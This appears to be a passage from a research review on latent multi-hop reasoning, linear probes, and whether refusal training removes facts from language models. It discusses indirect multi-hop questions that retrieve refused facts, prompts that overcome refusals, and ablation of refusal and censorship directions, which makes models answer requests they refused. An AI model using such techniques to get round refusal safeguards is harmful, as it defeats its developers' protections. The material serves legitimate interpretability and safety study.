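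The timing may explain some of the failures. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at the title at layer 8.9 on average, and Biran and colleagues first detected information moving to the last position at layer 10.2. When it failed, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9, but the information moved at layer 7.5, apparently too early to carry the bridge entity. In LLaMA 2 13B, however, both differences were slightly reversed.

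A second possible cause is that the model runs out of suitable layers. The vector for each token passes through each layer only once. If the layers that can look up John Lennon's wife come before the layer where "John Lennon" takes shape, the model has the fact but can't reach it. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there:

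vector at layer t ← vector at layer s, where t < s

For 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer. The patch contains only what the model had already computed from the same prompt, so the model had the information it needed to answer. However, Biran and colleagues tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as solved if any pair worked, so some of the correct answers may be due to chance. They also couldn't tell in advance which pair would work, and they don't present back-patching as a practical way to improve a model.

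### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Layer-Order Inversion* that models work through the hops in strict order. Most earlier evidence came from two-hop questions, so they used a set of questions with up to four hops and applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly.

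| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

With two hops, the bridge entity appears well before the answer in both models, which agrees with the findings of Biran and colleagues. With four hops, Llama's answer appears even before the first bridge entity. A model that completed each hop before starting the next could not produce this order.

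The evidence from GPT-J is weaker. On three-hop questions, its answer appears slightly before the second bridge entity (layer 5.1 versus 5.2), but always after the first. It also answered only 42 of the four-hop questions correctly. Readings from early layers are noisy, and a description may mention the right item by chance. Liu and colleagues filtered their outputs for this reason, and the four-hop result for Llama still held.

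One explanation extends the account of recall that Geva and colleagues proposed for single facts. At every position, early MLPs raise the probability of many related items at once, based on the words so far. By the end of a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas" may already favour "Austin" a little, even if the model has not yet formed a representation of "Texas". Attention in deeper layers then extracts the item that best fits the question. On this view, going from Dallas to Texas to Austin is the most likely path through the network, but it isn't a fixed procedure.

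Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early signal at the end of the prompt affects the answer, by copying corrupted activations into a clean run. In GPT-J, corrupting early activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer more than corrupting those at the subject, especially with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the activations at the subject mattered much more, so the stronger model relied less on the early signal. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation of the signal as a hypothesis and tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

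There is still good evidence that a model answers the two-hop Dallas question by finding the intermediate fact first. With longer chains, a model may retrieve a fact it refuses to state before it has represented all the links that lead to that fact, so a safeguard that looks for one of those links could miss the retrieval.

Chaining often fails in the same data. Llama 3 8B could state both facts separately for 1,029 of the two-hop questions, but it got 420 of them (41 per cent) wrong. With either three or four hops, it failed on 59 per cent of the questions for which it could state every fact. GPT-J failed on 56 per cent of such questions with two hops, 73 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Liu and colleagues found that in these failures the later facts were harder to read from the early layers, and the answer often did not stand out in the deeper ones.

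### Why two known facts may not combine

A commercial model's training data are too large and too poorly documented to show why some pairs of facts combine and others don't. For *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The training data contained every fact in isolation, plus 273,600 two-hop examples built from 95 per cent of the facts. The other 5 per cent appeared only in isolation.

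The model learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts came from the larger set. Later in training, it also improved on questions whose first hop was an isolated fact. But when the second hop was an isolated fact, the model's accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained, even though it could state that fact when asked directly.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the layers split the work. When the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only turn the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact. If the model has only seen that fact in isolation, its upper layers have not been trained to look it up.

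To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the vector at layer 5, where the bridge entity forms, to the vector at the final layer. The map fitted almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers do little more than convert a finished answer. It fitted much worse for two-hop questions. They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, feeding in internal vectors for the entity and relation instead of words. The model did substantially better on the two-hop questions it had been failing, even though this extra training included no two-hop examples.

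In a looped design, the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model in effect passes through the same layers twice. This raised accuracy to 97 per cent when only the second fact was isolated and to 84 per cent when both were. With natural-language facts and a Llama-style model, the figures were lower, at 74 and 62 per cent. Back-patching gives an ordinary model a similar second pass through its early layers, so the two studies support the same diagnosis.

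Larger models show a related weakness. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the answers during pretraining. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. One possible reason is that natural facts appear in many contexts during pretraining, some of which require the model to build on them, whereas an invented fact appears almost entirely by itself during fine-tuning.

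Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the required number of layers grew linearly.

Models can struggle to chain facts even when they do not have to recall them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that contain all the facts. Each prompt gives three people's birth years, says which of three other people was born in the same year as each of them, and asks for the birth year of one of those others. No model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years, and changing the wording, answer format or architecture did not help. A model that fails an indirect request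 may therefore be able to recall the fact easily but be poor at taking two steps at once.

### What recent models can do

High scores on two-hop questions can be misleading because a model can sometimes answer correctly without chaining the two facts. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" because that country often appears in text about her, or because it is a common answer in general. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) discuss this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data, and tried to remove those that a model could guess. On the remaining questions, models did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year,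 a difference hidden by a single average for two-hop recall.

By the start of 2026, the best models could chain facts with moderate reliability. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on natural facts, using questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 and 34 per cent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5 per cent. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

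The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler after the question, in this test a count from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model extra positions to compute at before it answers. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent. Repeating the question several times helped by a similar amount. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so he used a workaround and treated any reply containing written reasoning as incorrect. There is still a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

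Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 per cent when Greenblatt asked about more prominent facts, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three steps perfectly when it was given every fact in lookup tables and the tables and question were repeated. The failure that *Physics of Language Models* found is therefore not a permanent limit of language models, although matching entries in a table may be easier than reading sentences about birth years.

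A later informal test suggests a further jump. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models, with no written reasoning. Four of the prompts use the same chain at increasing lengths. The shortest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The other three replace "Belgrade" with increasingly indirect descriptions of the city.

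| How the prompt leads to Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Names the city | 100% | 30% |
| Names the Danube and asks for the national capital farthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
| Names Ulm, and reaches the Danube as its longest river | 62% | 4% |
| Refers to Ulm only as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The final step to Ulm is easy by itself, but adding it cuts Astra's accuracy by about two-thirds. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. These estimates are rough because there were so few prompts. Some questions may also have unintended shortcuts, although Subramani made up many of the questions for the test and thinks Astra is unlikely to have skipped steps in most cases.

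The improvement may come partly from Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped transformer, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block without writing any text. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Back-patching and the experiments of Zhang and colleagues point to the same remedy. But nobody has tested the loop's effect by comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model without it.

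Greater depth alone seems an unlikely explanation. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that the number of sequential steps Astra computes without writing is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as pretraining makes a model better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help.

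### Which indirect requests should work

If refusal training leaves recall intact, an indirect request should succeed most often when it is one hop away from the refused fact and both facts are well known. The Dallas question is a favourable case because Dallas is a famous city, the bridge entity is a place rather than a year, and the model may also have a shortcut to "Austin". Requests should fail more often if they pass through an obscure fact, a date or several bridge entities, or if they require a fact in the reverse of the order the model learned it.

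Whether the refused fact comes first or second in the chain also matters. In the Dallas question, it is the second hop. If a user asks which river flows through the capital of Texas, it is the first hop, and Austin becomes the bridge entity. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a fact only in isolation can use it as a first hop but not as a second. This may make little difference for the capital of Texas, since the pretraining data contains plenty of text that builds on that fact, but it could matter a great deal for an invented secret that researchers have added by fine-tuning. However, the river question contains both "capital" and "Texas", so a refusal triggered by those words is more likely to block it.

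A failure to chain facts can easily be mistaken for a successful refusal. Suppose a researcher trains a model to withhold 100 facts, then asks one indirect question about each, and the model reveals 33 of them. If it could answer only 35 of these questions before the training, 65 of the 67 failures would have happened without it. These numbers are invented, but answering 35 per cent of such questions would be ordinary for the models described above.

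The researcher therefore needs scores from before the training, both for the indirect questions and for each hop by itself, because the model will decline to answer the refused hop afterwards. The wording of a failure can also help, since a wrong answer such as "Houston" suggests that the chain broke, while "I can't assist with that" suggests a refusal.

Chaining facts is much easier when the model can write out its reasoning. Once it has written that Dallas is in Texas, it only has to recall the capital of Texas. But its own text now names Texas, the subject of the direct request, and this may trigger the refusal that the user's wording avoided. A model could therefore fail to reveal the answer either way, because it can't chain the facts when it answers immediately and it refuses when it reasons in writing.

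Results from one model may not carry over to its successor. A model like GPT-6 Astra may be able to answer a three-hop question that GPT-4 would nearly always have got wrong. If the developer applied the same refusal training to both, the newer model could reveal a fact that the older one had seemed to protect.

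## Probing for answers the model refuses to give

The recall experiments do not show whether a refused fact survives refusal training. One way to check is to train a linear probe on a model that does refuse and see whether the probe can predict the withheld answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) did this with three open chat models: the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and 01.AI's Yi-6B-Chat.

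### Predicting answers from a neutral sentence

They asked the models about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Every question called for a number, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the infant mortality rate of a country. The models refused 63 per cent of the time on average, but the rate depended heavily on the model and the question. These are some of the refusal rates for occupations:

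| Question about an occupation | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Yi-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Share who are women | 10% | 100% | 7% |
| Average yearly income | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Share with a substance abuse problem | 100% | 100% | 26% |

Training a probe requires labels, which refusals don't provide. Shrivastava and Holtzman therefore used two kinds of prompt that overcome refusal and took the number from each reply as the label. Separately, they gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation or person, without mentioning any attribute, and saved the vector at the last token in every layer.

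For each attribute and layer, they then fitted weights w to predict the number y from the vector x. The weights minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ|w|²

where the second term discourages large weights. They tested each probe on names it had not been trained on. A probe for IQ thus learns from some occupations what a high or low answer looks like in the vectors, and then predicts the answer for an occupation it has never seen. The fairer test for Austin described earlier works the same way.

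The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the model's answers. It is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For Gemma 2 9B, most correlations were around 0.7 and some exceeded 0.9. The two smaller models did significantly worse, although many of their correlations were around 0.6. Correlations were highest for countries, where they were above 0.8 for average IQ in all three models, and much weaker for political leaders and invented people.

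A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers (0.7² = 0.49). The predicted numbers could still be far off, since a probe whose predictions were all 20 points too high could have a correlation of 1. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the best layer for each attribute, which favours high correlations. Even so, correlations of this size on unseen occupations are unlikely to arise by chance. The vectors came from a sentence that contained no question, so the result extends the experiment on athletes, in which the model retrieved the sport as soon as it had processed the name. Here the model does something similar for attributes that it often refuses to discuss.

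### What the labels stand for

The labels are answers the model gave after a prompt overcame its refusal. Shrivastava and Holtzman rightly do not treat them as facts. Many of the attributes are badly defined or impossible to measure, so there may be no true value for the probe to find.

A model can make up an answer when it is pushed to respond after refusing. Gemma 2 9B almost always refused to give the IQ of a fictional person when it had only a name, which was reasonable because there was nothing to know. It still produced a number when the prompt pushed it to.

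The same could happen with real occupations. Suppose the vector for "surgeon" indicates long training and high pay, and the model uses this to estimate an IQ when forced to answer. A probe trained on those estimates will learn to read training and pay from the vector, so it will predict the answers well even though the model never stored an IQ for surgeons. In the Texas example, this would be like predicting that the capital is a large city in the south of the country without having any record of Austin.

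To partly test whether the models were inventing answers, Shrivastava and Holtzman took the vectors from the prompts that overcame refusal instead of from the neutral sentence. With one kind of prompt, nearly all the correlations rose by more than 0.1, which suggests that the prompt itself shaped some of the answers. With the other kind, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. Shrivastava and Holtzman take the generally small gains as preliminary evidence that the models were drawing on existing associations. That seems fair for countries and occupations, where the vectors from the neutral sentence already predicted much of the answer.

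Using questions with known answers avoids the problem. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model, added the true one if it was missing, and measured knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

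They calculated K from the model's output probabilities and from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe gives a higher K than any method based on output probabilities, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. When the answers were ranked by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to generate them, BMW came first and only three of the eight pairs were in the right order. The probe ranked all eight correctly. Across models and types of question, the probe found 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best method based on outputs. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced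 that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

None of these models was refusing, so the study shows that knowledge can go unstated without any refusal training. This makes it more important, when studying refused facts, to test the model as it was before refusal training. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also has an easier task than the model. The probe is given a proposed answer along with the question, so it tests recognition, whereas a model answering the Dallas question has to retrieve "Austin".

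### Carrying a probe across refusal training

Shrivastava and Holtzman compared each chat model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The base models do not refuse, so they answered the original questions directly. The researchers trained probes on the base model's vectors and answers, then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the chat model's vectors to predict the answers it gave once a prompt had overcome its refusal.

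For many attributes of countries and occupations, probes trained before fine-tuning worked about as well on the chat model as probes trained on the chat model. They should have failed if fine-tuning had erased or rearranged the relevant information. This is better evidence that the information survived than an ordinary probe provides, because the probe weights come from a model that had never learned to refuse.

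Transfer failed in other cases, especially for political leaders and invented people. In many of these cases, probes trained on the chat model also did poorly, so there may have been no information that a linear probe could detect. This does not explain every failure, and some information may have changed form during fine-tuning.

Successful transfer shows that the chat model's vectors still contain similar patterns, but not that its later layers can still use them. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for ordinary facts with activation patching. They gave base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They then copied activations between the two runs to find which layers and positions affected the verdict.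 In the Llama models, the resulting maps for the base and fine-tuned versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

Du and colleagues then copied vectors from one model into the other. The fine-tuned model could almost always use the base model's vectors, but the base model often couldn't use the fine-tuned model's. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts working and adds new ones. An indirect request could therefore retrieve a fact through the same representations as before refusal training, at least for facts like these. But the models were not refusing to state these facts, such as which country Paris is in, and training aimed at one particular fact could affect it differently.

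### From predictions to comparisons

A model might never use an attribute that it refuses to state, even if its vectors encode it. To test this, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked the models to compare pairs of countries, occupations or leaders, for example by asking which of two countries has more income inequality. They drew 15,000 random pairs for each attribute, so each occupation appeared in about 32 comparisons.

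They turned the results into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches. It gives each item i a score sᵢ so that

probability that i wins against j = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

An occupation whose score is 1 point higher than another's should win about 73 per cent of their comparisons. The researchers then checked whether the probe's predictions ranked the occupations in the same order as these scores. For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation exceeded 0.7 for both average IQ and the share of women. The correlations for countries were higher on average.

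Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as a sign that the models actively use the refused information. The models' answers are consistent across the two kinds of question, which would be surprising if they made up a new number every time. But this does not show that an indirect request works by itself. The models typically refused the comparisons too, so the researchers again had to use prompts that overcome refusal. They did not measure how often the models would have refused each comparison without these prompts, because generating those replies would have taken too much computation.

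One of the two best examples barely involves refused information. When asked for the share of women in each occupation, Gemma 2 9B declined to answer for only 10 per cent of them. The IQ result is more relevant because the model refused that question 80 per cent of the time.

The comparisons are also fairly direct, since they name both the subject and the attribute and leave out only the request for a number. Shrivastava and Holtzman describe, but do not run, a better test in which a user mentions their occupation and asks what to study next, and the model's advice depends on how much intelligence it associates with that occupation. This request would probably not trigger a refusal. If the probe's predictions matched the advice, the study would have shown that an association the model refuses to state can influence an ordinary answer.

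### When a perfect probe means nothing

A language model's vectors have thousands of entries, often far more than an experiment has prompts, so a linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the prompts.

In this example, three prompts, A, B and C, each have a vector with four entries. A coin toss labels each prompt heads or tails, and the task is to find weights that give a positive score for heads and a negative score for tails. The table does this for two different sets of coin tosses, using invented numbers throughout.

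| Prompt | Vector | First tosses | Score: twice the 4th entry minus the 2nd | Second tosses | Score: 1st entry minus the 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0, 1) | heads | 1 | heads | 1 |
| B | (1, 2, 1, 0) | tails | −2 | heads | 1 |
| C | (0, 1, 2, 1) | heads | 1 | tails | −1 |
| D (not used to choose the weights) | (2, 1, 2, 0) | ? | −1 | ? | 2 |

Both probes are 100 per cent accurate on A, B and C, and suitable weights also exist for the other six possible sets of tosses. Each label imposes one condition on the four adjustable weights, so three labels can always be fitted unless one prompt's vector is a linear combination of the others. But the probes have learned nothing about coins. For prompt D, the first predicts tails and the second predicts heads, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

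*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) demonstrated the same problem in real models by examining political censorship in nine open models from five developers, mostly Chinese. Frank wrote 24 prompts about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and matched each with a similar prompt about something else. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models, at every layer tested.

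Frank then trained probes on pairs of topics with no political significance, such as food and technology, as null controls, and these probes were perfectly accurate too. For the shuffled-label control, Frank assigned the labels "sensitive" and "not sensitive" at random 200 times. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the probes still reached 100 per cent accuracy from layer 3 onwards. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence of how a model represents politics.

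On prompts held out from training, accuracy across eight models was 73 to 100 per cent with the true labels and about 50 per cent, which is chance, with shuffled labels. Frank also left out one subject at a time, so that a probe trained on the other five had to classify prompts about, for example, Tibet. Accuracy at the best layer was then 94 to 100 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because Frank picked that layer after seeing the results and some subjects had only two prompts. For GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy averaged 79 per cent over a band of middle layers chosen in advance, compared with 95 per cent at the best layer.

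The held-out results suggest that the models represent political sensitivity in general as well as the individual subjects. Shrivastava and Holtzman also tested their probes on held-out names, so the coin-toss problem doesn't explain their correlations. Frank's probes differ from theirs in detecting that a question is sensitive, which a model would need to represent in order to refuse it, rather than detecting the withheld answer.

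### When later layers ignore what a probe finds

A probe can pass every held-out test and still find something the model doesn't use. Suppose two entries of a vector are both 1 whenever the answer is Austin and both 0 otherwise, and the later layers read only the first. A probe that reads only the second will always be right. When the answer is Austin, setting the second entry to 0 changes the probe's output but not the model's answer, and setting the first to 0 does the opposite.

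In a real network, the entry that the probe reads might represent a different property that correlates with the target, just as long training might correlate with IQ. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, gives both reasons not to treat a probe's accuracy as evidence of a cause. For example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* that a linear probe can perfectly recover a withheld answer even though the model never gives it.

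Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can detect and what affects a model's output. They used Gemma 2 9B, the model that gave Shrivastava and Holtzman their best results. They instructed it to answer factual true-or-false questions wrongly and used a probe to detect whether each statement was in fact true. The probe scored 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then broke the model's internal vectors down into features and ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared on both lists.

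Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6 per cent of the model's answers, while removing 16 random features changed less than 1 per cent. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 12 per cent, and removing 54 from both lists changed 27 per cent. So the features that contribute most to a good probe may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

However, when Tiwari and colleagues deleted the probe's whole direction, 18 per cent of the answers changed. The experiment covers one layer of one model and no refused facts, but researchers could follow up the work on occupations in the same way, by deleting the direction that predicts IQ and checking whether the model's comparisons change. The correlations alone cannot show whether the comparisons depend on that direction, because the comparisons and the predictions may both depend on something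 else, such as pay.

A model may also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from some vectors in the final layer that no longer affected the answer. Some vectors in the middle layers changed the answer when patched, even though a probe could read little from them. So the poor results for political leaders could mean that the models store those attributes in a form that a linear probe misses.

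### Removing the signal for a sensitive subject

Besides probing, Frank ablated a political direction in four models. The direction is the average difference between the vectors for the sensitive prompts and those for the matched prompts. If it only marks a subject as off limits, removing it should stop the refusals and leave the facts in place.

Frank reports that this happened in three of the four models: GLM-4, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Refusals disappeared, and none of the coded answers described the wrong event. Accuracy rose only slightly, however. People rated 15 of 32 answers accurate before the ablation (46.9 per cent) and 17 after it (53.1 per cent). The number of partly factual answers rose from five to seven.

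These three models had refused only 4 to 10 per cent of the prompts before the ablation, so there were few answers to restore. Removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed refusal rates by as much as 8.3 percentage points, so the effect of removing the political direction is hard to distinguish from noise in these models. The answers are good evidence that the ablation did not damage the models' knowledge, but only weak evidence that it made them give facts they had previously refused to state.

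The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, refused more often. It declined 23.6 per cent of a similar set of prompts, and removing the unrelated directions changed that rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. When Frank removed the political direction, the model stopped refusing but gave false or empty answers. It substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen Square and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, a political movement in 1950s China. Frank reports a confabulation rate of 72 per cent and describes these answers as containing wrong events or dates. In the detailed results, however, 39 per cent of the 96 answers had wrong events and 20 per cent had wrong dates, so the total evidently includes another 14 per cent that had lost the subject and contained only filler. Only 1 per cent of the answers were accurate.

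Under the association hypothesis, the fact and the refusal are separable. If the model instead represents "this is about Tiananmen Square" and "do not discuss this" with the same direction, any request that brings up the subject also brings up the reason to refuse. In the Texas example, going through Dallas would no longer help, because retrieving Texas would itself trigger the refusal.

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's knowledge is entangled with its censorship. A simpler explanation is that the method removes part of the subject along with the refusal. All the sensitive prompts concern China and most of the matched ones don't, so the average difference between them will include some of what the sensitive subjects have in common. Removing that difference could turn a question about a Chinese protest into one about some other historical event. Frank found that removing a direction taken from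 Tiananmen prompts alone eliminated nearly all refusals on that subject, whereas removing one averaged over eight subjects only cut refusals from 23.6 to about 18.4 per cent. The effective direction thus seems to contain a good deal of the subject.

The strength of the ablation may also have contributed. Frank replaced each vector h with

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

where v is the political direction, with length 1. Setting α to 1 deletes the direction exactly. For Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20, and most refusals persisted at 2 and disappeared at 8. The amount of the direction left in the vector is 1 − α times the original, so at 8 the model receives seven times the original amount with the opposite sign. This is closer to strong steering away from the subject than to removing a marker. A repeat with separate prompts for choosing α and testing the result doesn't help, because the model answered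 all of the test prompts even without ablation.

Neither explanation is certain, and removing a direction found in the same way produced no wrong events in the other three models. Removing a different direction, based on harmful and harmless requests, also produced no wrong events in Qwen3-8B. But none of the answers in this test were fully accurate. About a third were still refusals, 23 per cent were evasive and 13 per cent were partly factual.

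### Facts that censored models still hold

Evidence from two related models makes it less likely that Qwen3-8B confabulated because it had lost the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 questions on politically sensitive Chinese subjects and collected over 1,500 facts that belonged in the answers. They chose questions that the models usually answered badly but sometimes answered well.

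When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten replies to each question, one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26 per cent of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive subjects, it gave 73 per cent. The fine-tuning data contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have stored them already. They also avoided the main weakness of the probing study by checking the answers against facts instead of other answers from the same model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) has the same advantage, because the researchers trained models to keep particular secrets and so knew in advance what there was to find.

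The censored models often assert something false instead of refusing. Frank found an extreme form of this in Alibaba's later Qwen3.5 models, which refused none of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese but got the highest possible score for following the official line. The scores came from an automated judge, which tended to rate answers as more politically biased than human raters did. A wrong answer from such a model doesn't show that the model lacks the fact or failed at a step in recalling it, since the developer may have trained it to give that answer.

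Some of the clearest evidence that a model retains facts it refuses to state requires no probe or ablation. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave accurate and detailed answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English, including the most provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. Asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen Square, Hong Kong and censorship. The model had the facts, but whether it stated them depended on the language of the request. This fits the idea that refusal depends on the form of a request. However, the English questions were as direct as the Chinese ones, so they do not show what would happen if a question never mentioned the forbidden subject and the model had to infer it.

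## Where refusal is computed relative to the answer

A model that refuses to name the capital of Texas might still answer the Dallas question because it computes whether to refuse before it represents Texas. Researchers can check whether this is possible by finding the layers and token positions where the model computes refusal, and the information that triggers it.

### A direction that controls refusal

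Most of this work starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues defined in 2024. For the vectors x at a given layer and token position, it is

r = (average x over refused harmful prompts) − (average x over answered harmless prompts)

Ablating the direction, as described earlier, replaces x with x − (r̂ · x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the refused prompts average (5, 2) and the answered prompts average (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0), so removing the component along r̂ changes a refused prompt's vector from (6, 3) to (0, 3). The second entry, which might hold the subject of the prompt, stays the same. The first becomes 0, but answered prompts average 1 there, so even an exact removal doesn't turn a refused prompt's vector into a typical answered one.

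Arditi and colleagues took a candidate direction from each layer and position, tested the candidates on separate prompts, and chose one. When they removed it at every layer and position, open chat models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

The layer that supplies the best direction need not be where the model produces the refusal. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* reports that, in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing each layer's own direction at that layer gave the same result whether or not layer 12, the source of the best single direction, was included. Removing layer 12's direction alone, everywhere in the model, also worked. The model seems to represent refusal in many layers, none of which is necessary.

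### Several directions with shared features

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse in the same way regardless of the reason. They computed 11 refusal directions in each of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some directions came from harmful prompts, and one came from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Others came from prompts that were incomplete, required abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person.

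They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity was only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Adding the directions made the models refuse more often without making them better at choosing what to refuse. The test prompts were chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised both refusal rates to at least 92 per cent. Results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat were mostly similar, although the direction from incomplete prompts had almost no effect on Qwen. The wording of the refusals varied by direction. For example, directions from incomplete prompts produced short expressions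 of confusion, while some safety directions produced warnings about harm or the law.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any one of them reversed at most 14 per cent of the refusals in a common set of prompts, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81 per cent. In Llama, the figures were at most 39 per cent and 70 per cent. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left many of the others. That is hard to reconcile with the Gemma results, in which removing the main safety direction reversed only 1.8 per cent of refusals in the common set.

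A refusal direction computed from dangerous requests might therefore be the wrong one for an experiment on the capital of Texas. If removing that direction failed to stop the refusal, the refusal could still have a direction of its own.

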